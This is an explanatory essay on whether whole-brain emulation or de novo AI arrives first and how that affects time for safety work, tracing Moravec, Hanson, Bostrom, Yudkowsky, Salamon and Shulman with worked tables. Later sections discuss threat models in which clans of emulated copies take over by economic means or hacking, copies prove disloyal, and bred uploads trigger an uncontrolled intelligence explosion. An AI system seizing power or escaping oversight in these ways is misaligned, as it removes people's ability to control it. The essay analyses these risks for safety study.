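# Whole-brain emulation or AI first? How the race between two routes to machine intelligence affects the time for safety work

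## The two routes and why their order might matter

Whole-brain emulation and de novo artificial intelligence are two possible routes to a machine that thinks as well as a person. In whole-brain emulation, engineers copy a particular human brain into software, closely enough that the software behaves as that brain would. In de novo AI, they design or train a machine intelligence without copying any brain. Today's large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, are de novo AI. Either route could lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do roughly the full range of human cognitive work. Beyond that, either could perhaps lead to superintelligence, an intellect that greatly exceeds the best humans in nearly every field.

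Researchers who worry about the dangers of such machines care which comes first. A copied brain and an engineered mind would start with different motives, and people would have different ways of checking on them. The order might also affect how much safety work gets done beforehand. Safety work is the research and engineering meant to make powerful systems do what people want, or at least to keep them from doing great harm.

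### How an emulation would work

The word "emulation" comes from computing. A laptop that runs games written for an old console does so by reproducing the console's low-level operations in software. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, distinguish this from simulation, which only has to reproduce outward results. Their formal version treats the brain as a system with an internal state x(t), which changes by some rule f as inputs I arrive and produces outputs O(t) by another rule g:

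x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)),  O(t) = g(x(t))

A model with its own rules F and G simulates the brain if it gives the same outputs, within a tolerance, for the same inputs and nearly the same starting state. It emulates the brain only if F is the same as the brain's rule f, apart from a one-to-one relabelling of the states. Strictly, no model of a brain could pass even the first test for long, because brains are probably chaotic and tiny errors at the start would grow until the model and the brain diverged. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore suggest a softer standard, on which the model's errors need only be smaller than the noise present in a living brain, so that the model does something the brain might have done.

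*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference with a language model trained on one person's diary. The model could pick up the diarist's style and opinions. But if asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it would most likely invent one, because a diary holds far too little information to determine the state of its author's brain. A true emulation would find the memory trace, or report that there was none.

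Building an emulation starts with preserving a brain. After death, technicians fix the brain chemically to hold its fine structure in place, then cut it into slices often only tens of nanometres thick. The slicing destroys the brain. Binder (2026), in *Will Whole Brain Emulation Matter for the AI Transition?*, points out that if a team had overlooked an important molecule, it could not go back to look for it.

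Electron microscopes then image each slice finely enough to show individual synapses, the junctions through which neurons pass signals. According to Binder, a human brain has 86 billion neurons and 170 trillion synapses, and would need about 30 to 40 million slices. Software lines up the images and traces each neuron from slice to slice, and people correct its mistakes. The result is a connectome, a map of all the neurons and the synapses that join them. Electron microscopy captures shape but very little chemistry, so some laboratories instead swell the tissue in a gel until a light microscope can resolve its synapses. This method also lets them label particular proteins.

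To turn a wiring diagram into a working model, researchers have to know how each kind of neuron responds to its inputs, which requires recordings and experiments on living cells. They also need to know the rules of plasticity, the changes in synapses and neurons by which a brain learns and remembers. Binder treats this as a separate problem from scanning and regards the slow changes as the main uncertainty. The biophysics of how a neuron responds within milliseconds is well established, but the changes that store memories over hours and days depend on molecular machinery that nobody can yet watch, synapse by synapse, in an intact brain. A model that left out these slow changes might behave plausibly for seconds or minutes, but it could not form new memories.

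Finally, a computer has to run the model, with enough of a simulated body and surroundings to give it something to sense and act on. Researchers can then compare its activity with brain recordings they didn't use to build it, and its behaviour with the original's.

In principle, emulation doesn't require a theory of how thinking works. Sandberg and Bostrom argue that a database of the brain's parts, plus the local rules by which those parts change, could be enough, and that a team might have both and still not know why the whole is intelligent. They concede that in practice the team would need some understanding just to decide which data to collect. The plan also assumes that below some level of detail, coarser than single atoms, the particulars no longer affect behaviour, and emulation is infeasible if the brain has no such level.

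Emulation can also succeed to different degrees. Sandberg and Bostrom distinguish an emulation that shows the full range of human behaviour and learning from one that has most of a particular person's memories and skills and resembles that person more than it resembles anyone else. Much of the safety argument depends on the second kind, because its premise is that people could choose whose brain to copy.

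### AI without a brain, and AI that borrows from one

De novo AI skips all of these steps because it doesn't copy a brain. *The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence* (Eth, 2017) lists computing hardware and AI research as its two main requirements. According to *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models* (Schons, 2025), developers make a language model by setting its parameters to random numbers, having it predict the next words in a text, and adjusting the parameters whenever it predicts wrongly. The resulting "neural network" has very little in common with brain tissue. It does learn to imitate people from their writing, which is why Schons told the Allen Institute, a research organisation in Seattle, that language models are "in a sense" brain simulators. But any motives such a system has come from its training, not from a brain.

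Neuromorphic AI lies between the two routes and borrows the brain's working principles without copying any particular person. A developer might find out from neuroscience how the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, learns, then write an algorithm that learns in the same way. The borders are blurry, and Eth places a simulation of a generic human brain somewhere between neuromorphic AI and emulation. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net-harmful* uses the term "partial brain emulation" for anything that embodies some of what makes human brains powerful, even an accurate long-term model of a single neuron, and also for the knowledge needed to build it.

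Neuromorphic AI matters here because its developers could copy the brain's abilities without its motives. In *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"*, Steven Byrnes, a researcher on the safety of brain-like AI, describes the cortex as learning machinery that starts out more or less blank and is steered by innate drives, centred on the hypothalamus and brainstem. The drives act like the reward function of a reinforcement-learning program, which scores how well things are going. They score pain as bad and eating when hungry as good, and Byrnes thinks that compassion and the sense of justice grow out of them too. Programmers who reproduced the learning machinery would still have to write a reward function, and they could write any they liked, so good motives wouldn't appear by default. MuZero, a game-playing program, would make random moves for ever if someone set its reward to zero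 at every step.

A kind upbringing would not give a brain-like AI prosocial motives either. In *Intro to brain-like-AGI safety 12*, Byrnes compares the idea to raising a wolf or a chimpanzee in a loving human family, which people have tried, sometimes suffering serious injuries. The AI would need social instincts first, so someone would have to work out how they operate in humans and build them in. In a Foresight Institute talk, *Challenges for Safe and Beneficial Brain Like AGI*, Byrnes says researchers will probably know how to build powerful brain-like AI while still not understanding how to give it prosocial motives.

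Byrnes claims that the cortex learns from scratch, but acknowledges that most evolutionary psychologists would probably disagree. If evolution built a good deal of human nature into the cortex, a close imitation of the cortex might have some human dispositions too. That would reduce the worry but not remove it, since a developer who only wants the useful parts has no reason to imitate the rest.

An emulation would inherit the drives and character, good or bad, of the person whose brain was scanned. Eth, following Bostrom, adds that brain-like designs are messier than those programmers build from scratch, which makes it harder to give them values of the programmers' choosing. A machine only partly like a brain could therefore be as hard to steer as a brain, but without compassion as a safeguard.

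### Two kinds of race

People use the word "race" in two senses in this debate. The race between routes is about whether emulation or de novo AI arrives first, and it doesn't require anyone to compete. A neuroscience laboratory that slices mouse brains and a company that trains language models may pay no attention to each other, and one technology will still be ready before the other. The race between developers is competition among companies or states that each want to be first on whatever route they have taken. Eth uses the word both ways in one paper, for emulation and neuromorphic AI arriving close together in time and for firms under commercial pressure.

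The race between the two routes and the race among developers within a route can each happen without the other. If everybody became convinced tomorrow that emulation was two centuries away, the race between routes would be practically over, but AI companies would go on racing one another as before. If one institute had a monopoly on brain scanning and another had a monopoly on AI, neither would have a rival in its own field, but it would still be an open question which technology would arrive first.

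Competition between developers affects safety because caution takes time. Byrnes imagines a firm that keeps pausing its AI to examine the beliefs and goals it has developed, and loses out to a less careful firm that never pauses. Eth similarly fears that firms in a tight race will come to see safeguards as luxuries. Emulation is not exempt from this pressure, since rival firms could race to scan brains too.

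### Time for safety work

Either kind of race might use up time for safety work. The phrase sounds like a number of years, but ten years in which nobody works on safety are worth nothing. A better measure multiplies two factors:

time for safety work = calendar time before a dangerous system exists × useful safety effort per year

A race can reduce either the time left for safety work or the number of researchers doing it. In a hypothetical field of 1,000 researchers, 5% work on safety and the first dangerous system is ten years away. A race could bring that date forward by two years or draw some of the safety researchers into other work.

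| Case | Years left | Share of effort on safety | Safety researchers | Researcher-years of safety work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No race | 10 | 5% | 50 | 500 |
| Race shortens the calendar | 8 | 5% | 50 | 400 |
| Race cuts the effort | 10 | 3% | 30 | 300 |

The earlier date removes 100 researcher-years of safety work. The smaller share removes 200, even though the date stays the same. At a 3% share, matching the original total would take almost seventeen years instead of ten.

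These figures assume that the field stays the same size. If it instead grows by 20% a year from the same start, far more of the work is done in the last years, and the three cases come to roughly 1,300, 825 and 780 researcher-years. Losing two years at the end then reduces the total by nearly as much as losing two-fifths of the safety staff throughout.

How much of the safety work is useful depends partly on the route. Byrnes argues that the methods that get language models to follow instructions sensibly will not work on brain-like AI, because the two are such different algorithms. If so, years of work on one could be of little use if the other arrives. Some problems also have to be solved in sequence, so adding people does not speed up the work much. But emulations could do research too. The economist Robin Hanson, whom Eth cites, has estimated that they might generally think about 1,000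 times as fast as people do, so an enormous amount of safety work, or of work on more dangerous machines, could be done in one calendar year.

### Changing the order

The order in which the two routes arrive could matter even if changing it gained no extra years. Bostrom calls trying to change the order of arrival differential technological development, which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the hazards of the others. *Differential technological development* quotes a passage from his book *Superintelligence* (2014), which argues that a technology's effects depend on when it arrives, who develops it and in what context, and that funders and governments have some influence over all of these. For instance, a test that detects engineered viruses is more useful if it is ready before the viruses are.

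Changing the order in which the technologies arrive is different from delaying them all, as *"Slower tech development" can be about ordering, gradualness, or distance from now* explains. Delaying everything by five years would leave the order unchanged. It would still help if people were already doing useful work on the risks, because they would finish more of it before the technologies arrived.

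Eth thinks speeding up the protective technology is more prudent than trying to slow the risky one. Fewer people work on protection, so each newcomer makes a larger difference, while vested interests defend the risky work. A campaign for restraint might also persuade only the developers who already cared about safety, leaving the risky work to those who cared less. Eth also notes that speeding up one technology is more likely to change the order of arrival when two technologies are expected at about the same time. If emulation and neuromorphic AI were due close together, and de novo AI much earlier or later, research that advanced emulation by a few years relative to neuromorphic AI could easily change which of those two came first. A shift of the same size between neuromorphic and de novo AI might not change their order.

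The argument over the two routes depends on three questions. The first is which would arrive sooner if nobody interfered, and by how much, since a larger gap would be harder to reverse. The second is which would be safer to have first, considering both the first machine and whatever it helps to build next, because the losing route may well produce its own machine later. The third is whether anyone can change the order, given that progress towards one technology tends to bring others with it. Someone could believe that emulation was much safer and still refuse to fund it, because they thought the money would mostly end up producing neuromorphic AI.

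## 1988–2008: Uploading as an expected route, and the first roadmap

Between the late 1980s and 2008, it seemed a serious possibility that emulation would arrive before de novo AI. Computing power was getting cheaper at a rate that was easy to extrapolate, and AI had no comparable trend. Sandberg and Bostrom complained that nobody had a clear measure of how far AI was from success. Copying a brain would be very difficult, but the task had a well-defined end, and improved versions of existing machines seemed likely to be enough.

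Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, brought the idea to a general audience in his book *Mind Children* (1988). *Pattern Identity*, a later discussion of uploading, summarises its best-known scene. A robot surgeon opens a patient's skull, places a hand covered in microscopic instruments on the brain, and scans the first few millimetres of tissue. It then writes a program that does the same work as that layer, lets the program take over, and removes the tissue. It repeats this layer by layer until the skull is empty and the patient is running on a computer. Sandberg and Bostrom thought this an unlikely way to make the first emulation, because the machine would have to scan a living, changing brain while connecting itself to it, and they preferred slicing a dead brain. Ralph Merkle, a computer scientist, had worked out the engineering for that in 1989 and concluded that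 a complete wiring analysis of a human-sized brain was "only a few decades away".

Moravec did not expect brain-copying to produce the first intelligent machines. His essay *The Age of Robots*, from about 1993, calls the direct imitation of nervous systems "very slow", partly because examining a working brain is tedious. He thought conventional AI had solved perhaps a millionth of the problem, and he expected more from robotics. He saw uploading mainly as a way for people to keep up with machines developed by other means.

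### Hanson: what if AI is the hard part?

In *If Uploads Come First*, Hanson (1994) argued that uploading could come before AI. By the time computers matched the brain's raw power, people might still have no idea how to write a program as intelligent as a person, but they might understand small parts of the brain, such as synapses or single cells, well enough to model each one. Hanson compared uploading to porting software, which means moving a program to a new kind of computer. A programmer who knows the language can port a program without understanding what it does, whereas AI researchers were trying to write an intelligent program from scratch.

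The argument depends on AI being harder than neuroscience and microscopy. Hanson based this claim on his impression from nine years in AI research, and admitted that many AI researchers disagreed. Most of the essay is about what would follow if he was right.

Uploads are economically strange because they can be copied. A new worker normally takes two decades to raise and train, but a copied upload can start work at once. Hanson imagines a contract lawyer who is willing to be copied as long as the copy would find its life worth living. The copy can borrow the price of its own computer and repay the loan from its wages. In a made-up example, human contract lawyers earn $100,000 a year, the loan on the hardware costs $10,000 a year, and a few competent uploads would be content to live on another $5,000. Copying them is profitable at any wage above $15,000, so the number of copies grows until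 the wage falls to about that level. Most human contract lawyers then lose their jobs, and copies of one person make up a large share of the profession.

Total wealth would still rise. People who owned shares or land could stop working and get richer, while people who lived on their wages would struggle. Hanson therefore preferred taxing uploads to banning them. As long as uploads lived and traded among everyone else, he thought a revolt was about as likely as short people rising up one night to kill the tall.

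Part of this reasoning weakens the hope that emulations would be safe because they start out as decent people. The emulations willing to work for the least and make the most copies of themselves would soon make up most of the population. Lenders would speed this up by looking for capable people with "the most extreme and pliable values". In an open market, choosing a kind person to scan first would therefore not settle the motives of later emulations. Hanson did not present this as a danger, and he expected most uploads to be glad they existed.

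Hanson also argued against delaying uploading. If politicians held it back, computers would keep improving, so when uploading came, copies would be cheaper and faster, the change would be more abrupt, and the first few people to upload would have a bigger advantage over everyone else. He concluded that people who wanted a gentle transition should try to bring uploading forward. On this view, delaying a technology is not always safer, because the hardware to exploit it can accumulate in the meantime.

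### Bostrom: how much computing is a brain?

Hanson's story needed computers as powerful as a brain, and Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, tried to work out when they would exist. The paper, which he first wrote in 1997, has two estimates. The higher one counts signals:

10^11 neurons × 5,000 synapses each × 100 signals per second × 5 bits per signal ≈ 10^17 operations per second

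(The product is 2.5 × 10^17, but only the order of magnitude matters here.) The lower estimate, 10^14, is Moravec's. Robot-vision programs could already find edges in an image, as the retina does, so he worked out how much computing those programs needed and scaled up to the whole brain. The thousandfold gap reflects how much of the brain's activity might be redundant. If large groups of neurons fire together only to make a signal stand out from the noise, a program can replace the whole group with something simpler.

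The fastest supercomputer in December 1997 performed 1.5 × 10^12 operations per second. If speeds doubled every 12 to 18 months, machines would reach the lower figure between 2004 and 2008 and the higher one between 2015 and 2024. The first prediction came true. Bostrom reported in a 2005 postscript that IBM's Blue Gene/L had reached 2.6 × 10^14.

The hardware did not bring human-level AI, which also needed software. Bostrom suggested finding out how the brain learns and programming a computer to learn the same way, which is neuromorphic AI rather than emulation. His "wild guess" was that neuroscientists would know enough in about fifteen years, by 2012. He discussed uploading only in the 2005 postscript, as an extreme version of the same approach that might become possible with mature nanotechnology. By 2008 he gave less than even odds of superintelligence by 2033.

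Bostrom wrote in the 1997 paper that backpropagation, the standard way of training artificial neural networks, worked for networks of up to a few thousand neurons but did not scale well. Developers now use it to train large language models. Someone who believed in 1997 that backpropagation would not scale had good reason to look to the brain for a better method, or to copy the brain instead of searching for one.

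### The roadmap

In May 2007 the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at Oxford, invited neuroscientists, microscopists and computer scientists to a two-day workshop on what an emulation would require. Sandberg and Bostrom then wrote a roadmap based on the workshop, the first document to give numbers for every stage. They adopted the computer scientist Nick Szabo's rule that anyone who proposes an untested technology should also list its untested assumptions and the experiments that could refute them.

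The largest unknown was how much detail a model of the brain needs. *Whole Brain Emulation: A Roadmap* set out eleven levels, adapted from a scheme that the neuroscientist John Fiala presented at the workshop. Level 1 is ordinary AI, which represents thinking without simulating neurons, and level 11 tracks the quantum states of molecules. For most of the levels in between, it estimated the memory and processing power needed to run a human brain in real time, and the earliest year in which a million dollars would buy that much processing power.

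| Level | What the model keeps track of | Memory (terabytes) | Operations per second | Earliest year for $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Average activity of groups of neurons | 50 | 10^15 | 2008–2023 |
| 4 | Each neuron's electrical pulses, each synapse's state | 8,000 | 10^18 | 2019–2042 |
| 5 | Voltages and ion currents in each small section of a neuron | 10,000 | 10^22 | 2033–2068 |
| 6 | As level 5, plus concentrations of signalling and other small molecules | 10^6 | 10^25 | 2044–2087 |
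| 7 | As level 6, plus proteins and gene activity | 10^7 | 10^26 | 2048–2093 |
| 8 | As level 7, plus the states of protein complexes | 10^8 | 10^27 | 2052–2100 |
| 10 | Positions of single molecules | 3 × 10^14 | 10^43 | 2111–2201 |

The earlier year in each pair is based on computing getting cheaper at the past rate for supercomputers, tenfold every 3.7 years, and the later one on the slower rate for ordinary computers, tenfold every 6.4 years. A project with a billion dollars could start 11 years sooner on the fast trend and 19 years sooner on the slow one. The figures are rough. Multiplying the roadmap's inputs for level 4 gives 10^19 operations per second, ten times the printed figure, though by its estimate a factor of ten moves the date by only about five years.

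Sandberg and Bostrom chose levels 4 to 6 because that was the consensus in an informal poll of the participants. Two participants thought a cruder model might be enough, and two thought the first emulations might need to go as deep as level 8 or 9. The roadmap's main conclusion, that human emulation should be possible before mid-century if level 5 is enough, therefore combines firm arithmetic with an assumption drawn from that poll. The estimated date when $1 million would buy enough computing power ranges from 2019, for level 4 on the fast trend, to 2087, for level 6 on the slow one.

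More computing power can make up for less understanding. A programmer working at level 1 would have to know how thought works, but could run the result on a modest computer. At level 10 the programmer would need to know little beyond the mechanics of molecules, but the computer required may never exist. Emulation assumes that somewhere between these levels the parts are simple enough to describe and the computer is still possible to build. The modellers would not need to understand everything the parts do together. If some rhythm of firing turns out to be essential to thinking, a correct model of the neurons will produce it even if the modellers don't know what it is for.

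That only works if the list of parts is complete, and in 2008 researchers were still finding new ones. They knew of about ten major neurotransmitters, the chemicals that carry signals across synapses, and over 200 other substances that adjust how neurons respond. Sandberg and Bostrom judged it "very likely" that an emulation would need some of the undiscovered substances, although they expected each to be a small addition to the model.

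For scanning, the workshop agreed on a resolution of 5 × 5 × 50 nanometres, since the thinnest nerve fibres are about 50 nanometres across. Electron microscopes could already resolve that much detail, but they were far too slow. The roadmap uses the example of a 10-cubic-millimetre block of visual cortex, about the size of half a peppercorn. Imaging the block would have taken about 2,000 years with microscopes that shave away its surface, and 200 years with a new Harvard machine that stuck the slices to a tape for faster imaging. Imaging only selected neurons could take months, but an emulation needs the whole block. The roadmap expressed hope for a microscope with a thousand beams within ten years. A human brain is some 140,000 times the size of the block, so even this microscope would need around 30,000 years to image one, and finishing in a year would require about 30,000 such microscopes.

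### Why the last technology decides how sudden it is

Sandberg and Bostrom pointed out that scanning, neuron models and computers would probably not mature at the same time, and that how much warning people got would depend on which came last.

If computing power were the last requirement for emulation to be met, everyone would have years of warning before the first human emulation. A mouse brain has about 0.1% as many synapses as a human one, so at any given price a mouse emulation would become affordable 11 to 19 years before a human one. Cat emulations would become affordable 6 to 10 years before human ones, and macaque emulations 3 to 5 years before. Safety researchers could practise on these animal emulations first.

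If neuron models were the last technology to mature, the necessary computers and microscopes would already exist. A laboratory that worked out how synapses change could then go from emulating insects to emulating people about as fast as it could scan their brains. Such a project might also be small and cheap, which would let many groups try at once and make a race between developers more likely. Sandberg and Bostrom warned that society might then have "little time to consider the possibility" of human emulation.

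Later writers call computing power that is available before the models are ready a hardware overhang. The roadmap's price trends give a rough idea of its size, and so put numbers on Hanson's argument against delay. If the models were ready ten years after a million dollars could first run one emulation, the same amount would by then run between 35 and 500 emulations.

If scanning microscopes could not see some necessary detail, emulation would have to wait until someone found a way to see it, and the breakthrough could then be sudden. If the microscopes were only slow, the date would depend on funding, because a government or company could buy more of them. Money does much less to speed up the understanding of neurons.

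The roadmap's guess was that computing power and funding for scanning facilities were most likely to hold emulation back, but there was already evidence against this. In 1986, biologists had published the complete wiring of the roundworm *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons. In 2008 it was still the only animal whose wiring was fully known. A computer of that time could easily have run a model of 302 neurons, but nobody had the measurements of the neurons' electrical behavior needed to build one, probably because the neurons are so small and hard to study.

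### Yudkowsky: build the aeroplane first

While the roadmap was being prepared, Eliezer Yudkowsky, then at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, was arguing that AI would arrive before whole-brain emulation. He drafted the argument (Yudkowsky 2006) for a book that Bostrom was co-editing, where it appeared in 2008 as *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*.

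The chapter takes up the proposal that humanity should scan people into computers and gradually make them smarter before anyone builds an AI. Yudkowsky thought this order implausible. Years before instruments could copy a brain, they would be giving researchers detailed pictures of neural circuits, which the researchers would try to learn from. A computer able to reproduce all the brain's biological detail would also have far more power than an AI without that detail would need. And brains did not evolve to be modified, so turning an upload into a superintelligence would require a detailed understanding of how intelligence works, which the project was supposed to make unnecessary. He compared it to enlarging a living bird, step by step, until it was the size of a Boeing 747 and could still fly, which would be harder than building the 747.

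The bird analogy is a good argument against upgrading brains but a weaker one against copying them. Hanson's uploads are no cleverer than the people they came from, yet they transform the economy because they are cheap, numerous and fast. The point about circuit diagrams is harder to answer, although researchers had had the roundworm's complete wiring for twenty years without learning from it how to build an AI. Sandberg and Bostrom partly accepted the point. They agreed that a real understanding of the brain could probably be turned into AI, and that efficient simulations of the cortex's circuits might help AI development even without that understanding.

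Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about how quickly machine intelligence would develop on the blog *Overcoming Bias* in late 2008, and *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts. "Foom" refers to an AI improving itself so quickly that one project leaves the rest of the world behind. Yudkowsky thought that a few deep insights could cause this. Hanson thought intelligence consisted mostly of a vast stock of small tools and pieces of knowledge that no single team could assemble quickly. He expected even emulations to spread through a competitive economy, though very fast by historical standards. Their disagreement also affects whether emulation or AI should be expected first. A brain already contains the stock Hanson described, so copying one would skip the slowest part of the work. But if a few insights are enough, copying a brain is a slower route than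 building AI directly.

Yudkowsky's draft also describes a way to AI that requires neither a scanned brain nor a deep insight. Natural selection produced human intelligence without any understanding, and AI researchers might do something similar by accumulating algorithms that happened to work. He raised this as a route to catastrophe, because people who did not know why their program was intelligent could easily be wrong about whether it was friendly. Hanson had claimed that uploading had an advantage over AI because porting a brain would produce a mind without requiring anyone to understand minds. If trial and error could do that too, uploading would lose this advantage, and researchers could build AI without waiting for a theory of intelligence.

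## 2009–2012: The argument that emulation should come first

Some of Yudkowsky's colleagues at the Singularity Institute shared his fear that an AI built by trial and error would be a mind nobody understood. They thought it might be better for the first machine mind to be an emulation of a person, since people already know a good deal about what people want.

The idea was popular among singularity enthusiasts. Reason magazine's report on the institute's 2009 Singularity Summit, attended by about 900 people, described building AI on top of uploaded human brains as one way to make it friendly. In *Can Whole Brain Emulation help us build safe AGI?*, Anna Salamon wrote that "the vast majority" in an informal poll at a workshop there thought emulation would be a safer way into AGI. Those polled had chosen to attend a workshop on the singularity, so the result mainly reflects the views of enthusiasts.

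In early 2010 a forum essay called "Hedging our bets" urged people to work towards emulation because it was simpler and less risky than trying to build a friendly AI. Researchers at the Singularity Institute and the Future of Humanity Institute mostly agreed that it would be better to have emulation first, though they thought further analysis might change their minds. They were much less sure that speeding it up was the best use of money. Developing the theory behind a safe AI might take decades, which extra funding late on couldn't shorten, but building the institutions to govern emulations might take just as long. Early work might also do more good if it went to whichever technology would arrive with less warning, because fewer other people would be preparing for it.

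Salamon made the full case for emulation in a talk based on joint work with Carl Shulman, a colleague at the institute. The Singularity Institute, later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), released the transcript. MIRI (2014) dates the talk to AGI-11, a conference on general AI in Mountain View, California, in August 2011.

### An unstable stage

In *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, Salamon treated a world with emulations as unstable. If human researchers can design an AGI, emulations of them can design it sooner, so such a world would either go on to develop AGI or find a lasting way to end the research. Salamon named four lasting outcomes: human extinction, totalitarianism, an uncontrolled intelligence explosion and a controlled one. (An intelligence explosion is a rapid succession of machines, each designing a cleverer one.) The present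 world is also unstable and could end in any of the four. On this view, a detour through emulation should be judged by whether it raises the odds of a controlled explosion.

Salamon thought it probably did, partly because human motives are familiar. Psychologists know something about how people behave under pressure and temptation, and employers and governments have long set rules for them. A project could therefore choose whom to scan, and design the copies' incentives and checks, years before the technology was ready. Nobody can do the same for an AI whose design doesn't exist yet. Salamon claimed only that emulations would "maybe" care about keeping people alive, on a slide that also showed soldiers marching.

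Emulations might also be better than people at supervising the AI that came after them. An AI that thinks a thousand times as fast as its human supervisors could do a great deal before they noticed. Emulated supervisors running at the same speed could keep up, and there could be many copies of the good ones.

Their speed would also change how they did research. To someone thinking a thousand times faster than normal, a computation that takes a month seems to take 83 years. Emulated researchers would have plenty of time to think but very little computing to experiment with, and Salamon expected this to push them towards understanding their designs instead of trying things until something worked. She also borrowed Yudkowsky's joke, "Moore's Law of Mad Science", in which the minimum IQ needed to destroy the world drops by one point every 18 months as computers improve. Emulations would speed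 up along with the computers, so computers would never seem to them to get faster, and the law would no longer hold.

### Turning four years into four thousand

Salamon's best-known argument is about arms races, in which a developer with a long lead has less reason to skimp on safety. The United States, by Salamon's account, was four years ahead of the next country to build a nuclear bomb. If a developer with a similar lead got emulation first, and ran its emulated researchers at a thousand times human speed, the lead would feel much longer to them:

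subjective lead = calendar lead × speed-up = 4 years × 1,000 = 4,000 years

At a hundredfold speed-up, they would have 400 years. Bostrom later counted this longer lead among the possible benefits of emulation, according to *Superintelligence 27*, a reading-group guide to his book.

The formula doesn't include the number of researchers. A given amount of computing can run many emulations slowly or a few quickly. Roughly, the number of emulations times their speed can't exceed the total computing divided by what one emulation needs at normal speed. The table shows a few ways to split the computing between number and speed over a four-year lead.

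| Computing available (1 = one emulation at human speed) | Emulated researchers | Speed-up | Subjective years each | Researcher-years in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 4,000 | 4,000 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 10 | 40 | 4,000 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 1 | 4 | 4,000 |
| 100,000 | 100 | 1,000 | 4,000 | 400,000 |

A thousand times the computing that one emulation needs would be enough for only one emulated person, who would work alone for the 4,000 years. That is still eight times the 500 researcher-years that 50 ordinary safety researchers would do in ten years. A hundred colleagues who could argue with one another for 4,000 years would need a hundred times as much computing.

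The computing power would have to come from a hardware overhang, meaning spare hardware that already exists when the software arrives. Shulman and Sandberg examined this possibility in *Implications of a Software-Limited Singularity* (2010). Many people had argued that cheap computing would soon bring human-level AI, and sceptics replied that nobody knew how to write the software. Shulman and Sandberg pointed out that if the sceptics were right, human-level AI would arrive later but also more abruptly, because hardware would keep improving in the meantime. Hanson had opposed delaying uploading for the same reason.

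If computing prices followed the roadmap's trends, a fixed budget would take 11 to 19 years to yield a thousandfold surplus of computing power, and 18 to 32 years to yield a 100,000-fold surplus. A rich government could shorten the wait by spending a thousand times as much. But if the neuroscience were ready as soon as a large project could afford to run one emulation at normal speed, the four-year lead would provide about four years for safety work.

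So the plan works best if emulation arrives most suddenly, with the least warning for everyone else. The leader also wouldn't own all the spare computers. A rival that caught up could immediately run its own fast emulations, and anyone who had worked out how to build a de novo AI could immediately run that.

A large data centre might be able to run a thousand emulations at normal speed but still be unable to run a single emulation a thousand times faster. A nerve impulse lasts about a millisecond, so at a thousandfold speed-up the computer has a microsecond to reproduce it and pass the results between processors. Light travels only 300 metres in that time, which limits how far apart the processors can be.

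The rest of the world would also stay slow, so over four calendar years the emulations could do 4,000 years' worth of thinking about safety but run only four years' worth of computer experiments to test their ideas. The extra thinking time might be enough if safe AI is mainly a problem of theory, as many at the Singularity Institute believed. It would help much less if researchers mostly had to learn by building systems and watching them fail.

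An emulation project's lead would depend on preventing leaks. The Manhattan Project's lead lasted four years even though Soviet spies had obtained some of its designs, because the Soviet Union still had to make the plutonium. Someone who stole an emulation would have the finished product. If the theft happened after a month, the leader would have had 83 subjective years instead of 4,000. At the roadmap's estimate of 8,000 terabytes for a model with individual neurons and synapses, copying the file over a ten-gigabit connection would take about 74 days, so a competent security team might notice. Stealing the methods would be quicker, and might be enough for a rival with its own scanned brain.

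The leader also has to be ahead of every rival in both emulation and AI. A rival four years behind in emulation might be only six months from a de novo AI, in which case the leader has six months, or 500 subjective years at full speed. Someone then has to choose to spend that time on safety. Fast emulations can work on building AGI just as well as on making it safe, so if several groups have them, both kinds of work speed up and the safety researchers may be no better placed than before. They gain only if careful people control most of the emulations. A group that already had a monopoly on fast digital workers would have little to gain from rushing to AGI, which is some reason to hope it would be careful, but it might rush anyway.

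### Whether the copies would stay loyal

The plan also depends on the emulations doing what they were copied to do. Salamon argued that developers could test them far more thoroughly than anyone can test an employee. A person remembers being tested and behaves differently the next time, but a developer could restart an emulation from the same saved state over and over, see what it did in thousands of situations, and then give it a narrow role in which its behaviour was predictable. Salamon compared this to Foucault's Panopticon, the prison whose inmates never know when a guard is watching, and called it "sort of a dystopic vision". She acknowledged that moral objections might rule it out.

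Even someone without those objections would have trouble deciding how long to run the emulation. If the developers restart it from its saved state every few subjective months, they keep the person they tested, but that person can't remember the work so far and has to relearn it from notes. If they let it run for centuries, it may learn enough to solve the problem, but by then it will no longer be the person they tested. No one has lived even 130 years, so psychologists have no evidence of what 4,000 years of work would do to a mind.

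The familiarity of human motives is a good argument for emulation only if the copies are faithful, and the first ones might not be. In *Could we use untrustworthy human brain emulations to make trustworthy ones?*, Shulman (2012) wrote that it would be reassuring if the first emulations in wide use were mentally stable, humane, and loyal to the existing human population, but he doubted that anyone could count on this because the technology would improve gradually. A rough copy that could do useful work might arrive before a faithful one, and a developer in a race would be tempted to use it.

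Loyalty among the copies could be a problem. In a 2010 paper on emulations and superorganisms, Shulman argued that competition would favour groups of related copies willing to sacrifice themselves for the group, somewhat as worker bees do for a hive. A copy that didn't mind being deleted at the end of a task would be cheaper to use than one that did. Such groups could cooperate far better than any company or state, which might make global conflicts easier to settle but might also let one group override everybody else's values. Salamon's talk mentions the same danger, a clan of copies of one person that takes over by economic means or by hacking.

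### Breeding cleverer uploads

Another objection is that uploads could themselves start an uncontrolled intelligence explosion. Yudkowsky had thought that turning an upload into a superintelligence would require a deep understanding of the brain, but selection might make that understanding unnecessary. Somebody could make many copies of an emulation, change each one slightly, test them all on hard problems, keep the best, and repeat. Most changes would do harm, but the failures could be deleted and a success copied across all the hardware at once. Salamon accepted that this could work. The brain may be tangled like "spaghetti code", but evolution improved it by trying variations, and people could do the same by varying the brain or its education.

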